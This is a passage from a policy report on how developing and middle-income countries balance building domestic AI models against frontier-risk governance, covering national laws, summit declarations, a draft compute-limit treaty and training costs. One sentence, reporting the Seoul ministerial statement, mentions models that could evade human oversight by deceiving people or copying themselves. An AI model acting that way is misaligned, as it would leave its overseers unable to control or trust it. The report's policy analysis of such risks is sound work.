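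Vietnam's National Assembly, by contrast, passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does.

### Brazil's budget and Chile's shared model

In July 2024 Brazil's government presented an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais over four years, then roughly four billion US dollars. The plan includes a supercomputer and language models in Portuguese. It also sets aside about 103 million reais, less than half a percent of the total, for AI regulation and governance. This separate budget line allows a rare but imperfect comparison between spending on building AI and spending on its risks. The line covers all AI governance, not just catastrophic risk, some safety research may be funded under other headings, and planned money isn't always spent.

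Brazil has more binding rules on general-purpose AI than any other country in the twenty-jurisdiction study. Its 18 provisions come from three criminal, judicial or electoral instruments. For instance, courts that use generative AI must report adverse events within 72 hours, and the electoral court regulates people who distribute synthetic campaign material. The rules for courts and campaigns don't apply to the company that built the model. A much broader AI bill would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. The bill has been before legislators for more than three years, and it would leave sector regulators to set the reporting deadline.

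Chile's best-known project is Latam-GPT, an open language model for Latin America. The country's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence coordinates it with institutions from elsewhere in the region, and the development bank CAF supports it. Sharing the work spreads the cost, so each government has less spending to justify.

Chile's AI bill, introduced in 2024, has four mandatory testing provisions that would bind both developers and users of AI. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect it to pass in its present form. One described the government's text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and said that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either. The national consumer agency's recommendation that companies be transparent about AI has had more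 effect. After the agency issued it, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as machines, despite the industry's initial resistance.

### South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria

South Africa came close to having a national AI policy in 2026. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the government gazette on 10 April. It proposed a National AI Safety Institute, a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the news site TechCentral. The law firm Bowmans also lists an AI Insurance Superfund. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the department called the draft a work in progress.

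Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said the fictitious sources had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June and wanted the reworked version to set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

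The new draft of South Africa's AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November, the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

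South Africa's 100-million-rand fund began separately, when the investor Andile Ngcaba proposed it to President Cyril Ramaphosa at a lunch in Silicon Valley on 18 November. Ngcaba offered to provide a quarter of the money and wanted start-ups to use the fund to buy computing power, according to SAnews' *Business leaders propose R100m fund to accelerate SA’s AI ambitions* (2026). By 22 November Ramaphosa had adopted the idea as a venture-capital fund, alongside a credit guarantee fund. The sum is about six million US dollars, well under one percent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and much of it would be private money. It would support start-ups in AI and technology generally, and includes no plan for a national model.

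*SA eyes R100m venture capital fund to support AI start-ups* (SAnews, 2026) reports that Ramaphosa addressed both aims at the end of the trip. He said South Africans "refuse to become consumers" of AI and named job losses and cyberattacks as its main risks. His delegation of almost 300 people met frontier developers and chip makers, and he expected those meetings to inform the new policy. Trade unions and civil society are to join later delegations. The redrafting team will therefore have heard a lot from the companies whose models a safety institute would test, perhaps more than from people worried about those models.

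Kenya and Nigeria have drafted more demanding rules but not yet passed them. Kenya's AI bill of February 2026 would require developers to assess risks and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. In its 2025 strategy, the Kenyan government promised a channel for reporting serious incidents, which it has not yet created. Kenya has no well-known state AI model, but it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies, so its officials can learn from other countries' tests.

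In September 2025 Nigeria's communications ministry and the start-up Awarri released N-ATLaS, a state-backed open model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria's digital economy bill would require developers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit AI auditors and require the minister to publish a yearly report. The bill contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents.

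Schwab and colleagues noticed that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting stricter duties for developers than countries with larger AI industries. They leave open whether smaller AI industries generally go with stricter bills. One possible reason is that a bill burdens almost no one until it passes. Another is that a country with few AI companies has few to lose, although Chile's private sector still opposed its bill. Drafters may also have borrowed from the EU. None of these explanations requires much concern about superintelligence, so the strictness of the bills is weak evidence of such concern.

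### The states that aim larger

South Korea wants models close to the frontier. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete in building national foundation models, offered them computing power and data, and set a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Part of the motive was political. Yew and colleagues trace Korean interest in home-grown models to an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, though the South Korean government holds that there is no dispute. Taiwan has also worried about how foreign models answer politically charged questions.

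South Korea is also the only jurisdiction in the study, apart from the EU, to have legislated binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act and a decree of January 2026 apply the heaviest duties only to models that were trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, have state-of-the-art ability and meet a test of how severe their risks are. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but not South Korea's heaviest duties.

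No company based in South Korea had crossed the higher threshold by July 2026, so the duties could bind foreign laboratories without slowing the national teams. That makes it easier for the government to pursue both aims. But the law has large gaps. Schwab and colleagues found that it lists critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability among the risks, but not loss of control or AI's potential to help people build weapons. It exempts AI built and used solely for defence or national security. South Korea asks for AI incident reports only in voluntary guidance for financial firms, though a draft notice might partly fill that gap. The country's safety institute can test models but cannot require changes to them.

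The UAE put public money into large models early. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, released an open-weight model called Falcon 180B. Its 180 billion parameters make it far too large to run on a phone or an ordinary office computer.

The UAE has also written more than its peers about loss of control. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on that subject in the twenty jurisdictions come from Emirati documents, but most of these are non-binding ethics principles. The UAE imposes no duty to report serious incidents, and only two of its 32 provisions deal with assessing large-scale risks.

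The Emirati institutions may prove more important than the principles. In June 2026 the UAE created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data with enforcement powers, which very few bodies created for AI have. The central bank's guidance on AI is formally voluntary, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The UAE could therefore act faster than a country that would first have to pass a law, though neither fact shows that anyone is preparing for a catastrophe caused by a foreign model.

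Saudi Arabia's ambitions place it in the same group, though Schwab and colleagues did not include it. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company launched in May 2025 to build data centres and develop the Arabic model ALLaM. The Saudi Data and AI Authority has published ethics principles for AI in general, but these do not amount to a plan for frontier risk.

### Countries that build no model

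Most governments will never train a language model of any size. The fullest statement of their position is the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, compiled with Rwanda's ICT ministry. It draws on feedback from members of the Forum of Small States, a diplomatic grouping of 108 countries. The members complained of too little money, talent and data, and of markets too small to give them economies of scale or a significant voice in how AI develops.

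The advice is that a small state should pick a few sectors and start with pilot projects in public services. It should rent computing power from cloud companies for work that isn't sensitive, and build its own data centres for needs such as national security. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, and AI chatbots there help call-centre nurses decide who needs urgent care. In Mauritius, the sugar-cane authority uses drones to monitor the fields. These governments care more about getting AI that works soon than about who trained it.

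Some members do build their own models. Bhutan reported that it was developing a national language model, and Finland used only Finnish models in a trial of AI for drafting laws. Still, the Playbook emphasizes skills, data and shared tools more than national models. Yew and colleagues see in it a different idea of sovereignty, in which small states gain control by pooling demand and talent instead of building everything at home.

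IMDA and its Rwandan partners list errors, bias, toxic output, misinformation and cyberattacks as risks. They suggest starting with existing laws on data protection and misinformation, and offer free testing kits because testing is expensive. They write nothing about catastrophic risk, partly because the Playbook appeared in September 2024 and answers questions that members had asked. A newer report, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), draws on work with eleven countries and territories and still focuses on trust, safety and performance in everyday adoption.

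Pooling is arguably more useful against frontier risk than for building models. A laboratory is unlikely to give Lesotho early access to a new system, but it might give access to an institute that tests on behalf of 108 governments. Singapore could host such an institute. The Playbook's joint programmes cover training for officials and exchanges of good practice on subjects such as data flows, but not yet shared warnings or emergency plans.

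### Four positions, and one country still deciding

| Country | Model | Public backing | Official text bearing on catastrophic risk | Body in charge | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | SEA-LION | 70 million Singapore dollars, announced 2023 | Voluntary testing framework covers weapons uplift | Safety institute without enforcement powers | Builds small and tests |
| Brazil | Portuguese models, planned | 23-billion-real AI plan | Broad bill unpassed; bans in force concern manipulation, children and rights | No safety institute; courts and sector regulators | Drafts strict rules |
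| Chile | Latam-GPT | National AI centre, with the bank CAF | Unpassed bill with testing duties | No safety institute | Drafts strict rules |
| Kenya | None well known | National strategy, 2025 | Unpassed bill with risk-assessment duties | Commissioner proposed in the bill | Drafts strict rules |
| Nigeria | N-ATLaS | Communications ministry | Unpassed bill with risk-assessment duties | Minister would report yearly | Drafts strict rules |
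| UAE | Falcon | State research institute | Non-binding principles on loss of control | Federal AI authority, for AI in general | Builds large |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Company owned by the sovereign wealth fund | General ethics principles | Data and AI authority, for AI in general | Builds large |
| South Korea | Several, from competing teams | State computing power and data | Binding duties on the largest models; no catastrophe named | Safety institute without enforcement powers | Builds large |
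| Rwanda | None; health chatbots | Training and pilot projects | Playbook covers everyday harms and cyberattacks | ICT ministry, for AI in general | Adopts and pools |
| South Africa | None | 100-million-rand fund proposed, partly private | Draft policy withdrawn | Safety institute proposed in that draft | Undecided |

These positions are approximate, and some countries hold more than one. Nigeria, for example, is building a small model and drafting strict rules. India would be closest to Singapore, though it has more models and does less testing. Brazil's budget is large enough to put it among the large builders if it completes its planned supercomputer and models.

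The table offers little evidence that building models causes a country to neglect frontier risk. If it did, Rwanda should have done more about that risk than Singapore or South Korea, but it has done less. The countries with the most developed policies on both aims are also the richest, and wealth probably explains much of the pattern. Comparing countries of similar income, such as Kenya and Nigeria, would be a fairer test, and the results for those two are close. Nigeria has the state-backed model and Kenya has somewhat broader rules on paper, but neither has passed its bill.

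The column on responsible bodies is the most worrying, because no country in the table has publicly given one body both the job of dealing with catastrophic risk from foreign models and the power to act on it. The UAE has an authority with the power to act but a general mandate, while Singapore and South Korea have institutes that can look for the danger but can only give advice.

### What silence is worth

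Several of these texts contain nothing about catastrophic risk. It is tempting to conclude that the governments behind them don't care, but how much silence reveals depends on how often a worried government would also keep quiet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a given government is as likely to be indifferent as concerned, and that 95% of indifferent governments and 70% of concerned ones would publish nothing. Then

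$$P(\text{indifferent} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.70} \approx 0.58$$

Silence would move an observer only from 50% to 58%. If just 20% of concerned governments kept quiet, the figure would be 83%.

Many governments probably do keep quiet and, as in India, their security agencies may have worries they never publish. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study because they couldn't tell whether a document was unpublished or didn't exist. A government may also be relying on another jurisdiction's rules. The expert who reviewed Switzerland's entry attributed the country's lack of its own rules to the reach of EU law.

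For each jurisdiction, the researchers used fixed search terms and asked an outside expert to check the result. Where they found nothing, that deserves some weight, and more than a casual reader's impression would. It deserves a little less for the UAE and South Korea, where the team relied partly on machine translation. Firms can also face real pressure without a law. Japan has no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese interviewee explained that firms take a ministry's "guidance" to mean "obey".

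South Africa is the clearest example of why a lack of provisions doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern. It is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions with no relevant provision in any area, but its cabinet had approved a draft that proposed a national AI safety institute. The minister withdrew the draft because it contained invented references.

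## What countries have signed together

Several governments that have published little about catastrophic AI risk at home have signed statements about it abroad. In November 2023, 28 countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at the first global AI summit in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and that people might have trouble controlling them. The declaration did not oblige them to act on these risks. India's economists left loss of control out of their chapter two years later, although their government had acknowledged the risk by signing the declaration.

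### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to AI safety in the main text of each summit. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | References to AI safety | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
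| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Brazil, China, India, Russia, South Africa |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United Kingdom, United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming | 0 | None of the main AI powers |

At Bletchley Park, governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release, partly through AI safety institutes. Britain, Singapore, the EU and the United States then set up institutes or similar offices.

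India was more involved in the Seoul summit than its row in the table shows. A small group of mostly rich countries issued the leaders' declaration, but 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In it, the ministers discussed models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. No later summit text has described catastrophic risks as specifically.

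Sixteen companies also agreed in Seoul to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The signatories included Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the state body that developed the Falcon models.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which widened the subject to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. Britain and the United States, the two notable holdouts, refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The British government complained that it was unclear about global governance and did too little to address AI's effect on national security. The American vice-president wanted to talk about opportunities and warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation.

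### The New Delhi declaration

India presented its summit as the first in the series hosted by a Global South country, and the declaration attracted far more signatures than its predecessors. The total varies by date and source. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Governments probably kept adding their names after the summit closed.

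The embassy's list includes all 27 EU members but only 12 of the African Union's 55. South Africa and Nigeria are missing, though either may have signed later. The list does include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States. A statement that all these governments could sign within days was unlikely to constrain any of them much.

The signatories mostly "recognize" things or "take note of" them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear. In the passage on security, the signatories acknowledge that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognize the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that allow innovation while serving the public interest. A government could sign all of this whether it did nothing about frontier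 models or had the world's strictest testing regime.

Most of the rest concerns access. The signatories take note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed, and of a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another. A second platform, the Trusted AI Commons, would collect tools and benchmarks that anyone can adapt. According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating systems in the Global South. The two commons look like the same project. If so, some practical safety work survived the negotiations although the word "safety" was dropped, and counting how often the word appears understates what India was willing to support.

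The companies' promises changed more than the governments' did. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments could better judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to test them more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful to a country like India, but neither covers dangerous abilities or would stop a release. The earlier Seoul commitments still stand on paper, but the New Delhi commitments added nothing to them.

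### Why "safety" disappeared

As host, India certainly shaped the last step in the fall from 15 references to none. It chose the seven working groups and the theme of "impact", and had commercial reasons to prefer an optimistic meeting, which produced more than 200 billion dollars in investment announcements. Still, the fall may not mean that concern declined, or that the Global South was responsible for the last step.

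But the word "safety" was already out of favour in two of the countries that had done most to promote it. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies went on testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American government had refused to sign the Paris text, which mentioned safety six times, but it signed the New Delhi text, which didn't mention it at all. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that dropping the word helped win the American signature.

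Wider participation can also remove a sentence without anyone changing their mind. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a sentence on catastrophic risk, governments decide independently, and one refusal is enough to delete it. The chances that the sentence survives among 28 countries and among 92 are

$$0.98^{28} \approx 0.57 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{92} \approx 0.16$$

Governments influence one another, and a host can keep a sentence that some countries reject and go ahead without their signatures, as France did. The calculation still shows how a text with many signatories can be blander than the views of nearly all of them.

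India signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration within 27 months. Its officials are unlikely to have changed their view of catastrophic risk each time. Joint texts are better evidence of what governments were willing to sign than of what they believed. They are most informative when a government goes beyond the shared wording or refuses to accept it.

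### What the BRICS leaders agreed in September 2026

BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and now also includes South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE. Its leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, in the same month that the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. In an opinion column in The Pioneer, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) complained that the leaders had recognised AI's risks but offered no restraint on frontier development.

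The AI passage in the BRICS New Delhi declaration is mostly about growth. In Xinhua's Chinese text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), the leaders recognise that AI offers enormous opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development. They describe its use for growth and social welfare as vital to a fair and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South. They also praise China's World AI Conference in Shanghai for strengthening cooperation. Zhang's (2026) English report, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reduces this to one sentence about opportunity.

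Those two versions are abridged and leave out what the leaders said about safety. They called for international cooperation on AI's accessibility, safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report. MK acknowledges this too, but objects that safety was only one item on a list of desirable things.

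President Xi Jinping proposed a BRICS "community" for open-source AI, in which members would cooperate on developing and using large language models, and China would run seminars and training courses. He also invited members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body of nearly 30 countries that Beijing had set up. The declaration did not explicitly endorse his plan. Free Chinese weights and training are attractive to a country that wants a domestic model, and they would reduce its dependence on American companies. But the country would then depend on China's willingness to keep publishing its best work. Xi stressed a balance between development and security, and official commentary suggested that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models.

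The criticism describes the text fairly, since the reported passages contain no request that any laboratory slow down, submit to inspection or stop at a given level of ability. But it is too harsh on the leaders, partly because of how such texts come about. The leaders say in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) that India's year in the chair had involved more than 400 meetings in 30 cities. The main AI message was ready by May. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the foreign ministers' document that month already stressed growth, sustainable development and access to AI resources. That document was India's own text because the ministers could not agree on a joint declaration, which Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) attributes to differences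 over the Middle East. Diplomats who had found AI wording that every member could accept had little reason to reopen it in the last few days, least of all over a request that China restrain its own companies.

South African President Cyril Ramaphosa went much further, proposing that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He wanted it to include principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards that grow stronger as AI becomes more capable. His proposal covers most of what a safety researcher would ask of a middle power, and combines it with investment in developing economies' own AI capacity. South Africa is the only country in the twenty-jurisdiction study with no relevant provision.

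The October meeting of BRICS parliaments is a somewhat better test of whether the companies' call had any effect, since the delegates had had several weeks to consider it. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that they backed equitable access to AI for the Global South and the use of digital technology for development. Parliamentarians don't speak for governments, and a short news item may leave out what they discussed about safety, but access was clearly still the issue the group most wanted to raise publicly.

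### Africa's strategy and the United Nations

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, starts from the same priorities. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and urges member states to write national strategies, train people, build up African datasets and computing power, and use AI in areas such as farming, health and education. Reducing risk is one of its five main areas of work, with most attention given to local risks such as bias, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to African cultures and languages. Member states don't have to follow the strategy, and many have little money for it. It may be most useful for frontier risk as a common position, because 55 countries negotiating together are harder to leave out than Malawi alone.

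Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where each has a vote, than at summits where the host decides whom to invite. In their 2025 statement on AI governance, the BRICS leaders said it should have the UN "at its core" and warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that partly meet this demand. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all member states and is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

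The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Days later both countries signed the New Delhi declaration. The American government evidently objected to a UN body, not to international statements on AI as such.

For a country without an AI safety institute, the panel could provide cheap advice that no laboratory has paid for. But its experts analyse existing research and do not test models, and the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from both bodies' work. If a company discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the panel would probably learn of it no sooner than everyone else. Ramaphosa's proposal for compulsory incident reports would fill part of this gap if American and Chinese companies agreed to file them.

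Developing countries made fairly consistent requests in 2026, mostly for a share of the technology and a say in decisions about its limits. BRICS ministers asked for easier access to AI resources, and BRICS leaders asked for more representation in global decision-making. Ramaphosa asked for investment in domestic capacity alongside safeguards. None of these governments asked rich countries to stop worrying about safety.

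### A draft agreement against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of the kind of agreement that the summits have avoided. The institute is a non-profit that has long argued that misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

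The agreement would limit the computation that goes into training. Runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations would be illegal, runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free. The computation for training a standard language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of word fragments in the training text. The limits would affect domestic models very differently depending on their size and on whether a country adapts a model or starts from nothing.

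| Training job | Approximate operations | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 10-billion-parameter model on 50 billion fragments | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | Free |
| Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion fragments | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion fragments | $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ | Illegal |
| Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion fragments | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | Illegal |

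Most of the work that Bhashini, SEA-LION and N-ATLaS are meant to support could continue. The UAE could not train a successor to Falcon on the same scale, and South Korea would probably have to abandon its attempt to get close to the frontier.

States without a frontier laboratory would have to put any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a facility open to monitoring. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Running at a typical 40% of their rated speed, they could finish the adaptation job in the table in under a week, but would need about three years to train the 10-billion-parameter model from scratch. A university could therefore adapt models on its own machines without monitoring, but a national training programme would have to accept inspectors. Members would also restrict chip exports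 to countries outside the agreement and help enforce its rules, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. Scher and colleagues do not rule out stronger action to disrupt a project that continues despite these measures.

The ban on research may be the hardest part for poorer countries to accept. It covers work on better general-purpose training methods, because such methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ in five years, and anyone could train it without permission. The ban makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters think. But countries with few chips also hope to catch up by getting more from less computation, and the agreement would forbid an Indian laboratory from developing a way to train models with far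 less of it. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

In return, these states would get some protection from a disaster they could not otherwise prevent, and they could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues suggest also offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, but are vague about how much. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all reluctant states. The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, though the council could later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

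A government in the Global South might compare the draft agreement to nuclear non-proliferation, in which most states gave up a weapon that five were allowed to keep. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the leading powers would have to stop too, but they would still keep the best existing models, most of the chips and control of the council. MK anticipates this objection in arguing for a much milder measure, a temporary and verifiable pause with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and a fixed review date. MK argues that India should pair restraint with wider access, public computing and local-language systems, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". Ramaphosa proposed something similar, and a revised draft that spelled out such benefits would probably win more support in Delhi or Pretoria.

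No government appears to have endorsed the draft. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that the plan could become less effective as AI and the methods for building it advanced. They therefore suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later. Mandatory incident reporting would fit that first stage, and a country without a frontier laboratory could propose it.

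## What small domestic models cost and how well they perform

Governments choose small domestic models largely because they are cheap, though how cheap depends on which expenses are counted. Renting the chips for one training run is the easiest expense to price, but for a small model it is usually a minor part of the total.

### The price of a training run

At six operations per parameter per token, or word fragment, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes

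$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{12}) = 9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. If a data-centre chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the job takes 625,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that comes to $1.25 million. A run at the Californian threshold for a frontier model, $10^{26}$ operations, would cost about $139 million.

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than either. Alibaba trained its open-weight Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and adapting it for Singapore's SEA-LION family took only another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

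| Training job | Operations | GPU-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting Qwen3-32B on 100 billion tokens | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 13,000 | $27,000 |
| 30 billion parameters from scratch, 5 trillion tokens | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | 625,000 | $1.25 million |
| Alibaba's original Qwen3-32B run | $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.8 million | $9.6 million |
| A run at the Californian threshold | $10^{26}$ | 69 million | $139 million |

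On these assumptions, Alibaba's original run cost 360 times as much as the regional addition.

These prices are optimistic, judging by the machine time reported in AI Singapore's technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The team adapted two open-weight models from the chip maker Nvidia, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model uses only a tenth of its parameters for any one token, so the calculation of operations uses 3 billion and 12 billion. On 32 chips, the smaller model took 114 hours and the larger one 187 hours, worth about $7,300 and $12,000 at two dollars per chip-hour. But each chip managed only about $2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second for the smaller model and $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ for the larger, between a quarter and a half of the assumed rate. Sparse models are hard to run efficiently, and a conventional one might do better. Still, a finance ministry should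 probably expect the 30-billion-parameter run priced above to cost between $1.25 million and $4.5 million.

Staff can easily cost more than chips. To take modest, hypothetical figures, 25 engineers at $50,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million over two years. New text is expensive too. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) paid 16 cents a word to have maths problems translated for *DeepSEA*, a Google Research test of AI in Southeast Asian languages. At that price, ten million words, a tiny amount by training standards, would cost $1.6 million.

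Teams also run many experiments before the final run, and some runs fail. India's support for the start-up Sarvam gives some idea of the total. Sarvam received more than 4,000 chips for six months, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. In February 2026 it launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Those chips could supply 17.5 million GPU-hours, which is 28 times the amount in the worked example and would be worth $35 million at two dollars an hour. Sarvam may not have used every hour, and the larger model presumably used a large share of them.

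Running the model is a further cost, about $17,500 a year for one chip rented around the clock. According to the World Bank, a commercial model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost seven cents per million tokens by late 2024, down from $20 two years earlier. At that price, $17,500 buys 250 billion tokens, so the ministry's chip would have to produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second, continuously, to match the commercial price. A busy national service might reach that rate, but a pilot in 18 classrooms would not. Most ministries that run their own model will pay extra for privacy and control, which may well be worth it.

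Some languages also need more computation per sentence. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that Nvidia's software splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's own earlier software did. A question in Tamil therefore takes roughly five times the computation, and a Tamil document reaches the limit on how much text the model can read at once five times as fast.

Adapting an existing model, rather than building one, costs too little in computing to crowd out work on frontier risk. Renting chips for the larger SEA-LION adaptation, excluding the final rounds of training, costs less than a tenth of the roughly $150,000 that one outside tester might spend on frontier agents in a year. A shortage of engineers would better explain why a government adapts models but does no testing, since the same few people could do either job.

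### What governments have budgeted

Whole programmes cost much more than training runs. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) collects the sums that governments had disclosed by November 2024.

| Programme | Disclosed budget | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE, Taiwan | $7.4 million | Adapting Meta's Llama models |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | About $15 million | Training a Dutch model from scratch |
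| Jean Zay upgrade, France | About $44 million | 1,456 H100 chips, among other things |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | $52 million | Models for 11 regional languages |
| Gefion, Denmark | About $100 million, 15% of it public | A supercomputer with 1,528 H100 chips |
| Santos Dumont, Brazil | About $320 million | A planned supercomputer upgrade |

The Singaporean figure overstates the cost of SEA-LION because the programme also pays for a second national model, as the minister explained in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

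Even so, the chips for the final training run must have been a tiny part of the programme's budget. The largest model in the first SEA-LION generation had seven billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens of text. On the assumptions above, that run would cost about $57,000, or 0.1% of the budget. The team used older, slower chips, so the true figure was probably a few times higher. The rest of the budget has to cover staff, data, later models and the programme's other work.

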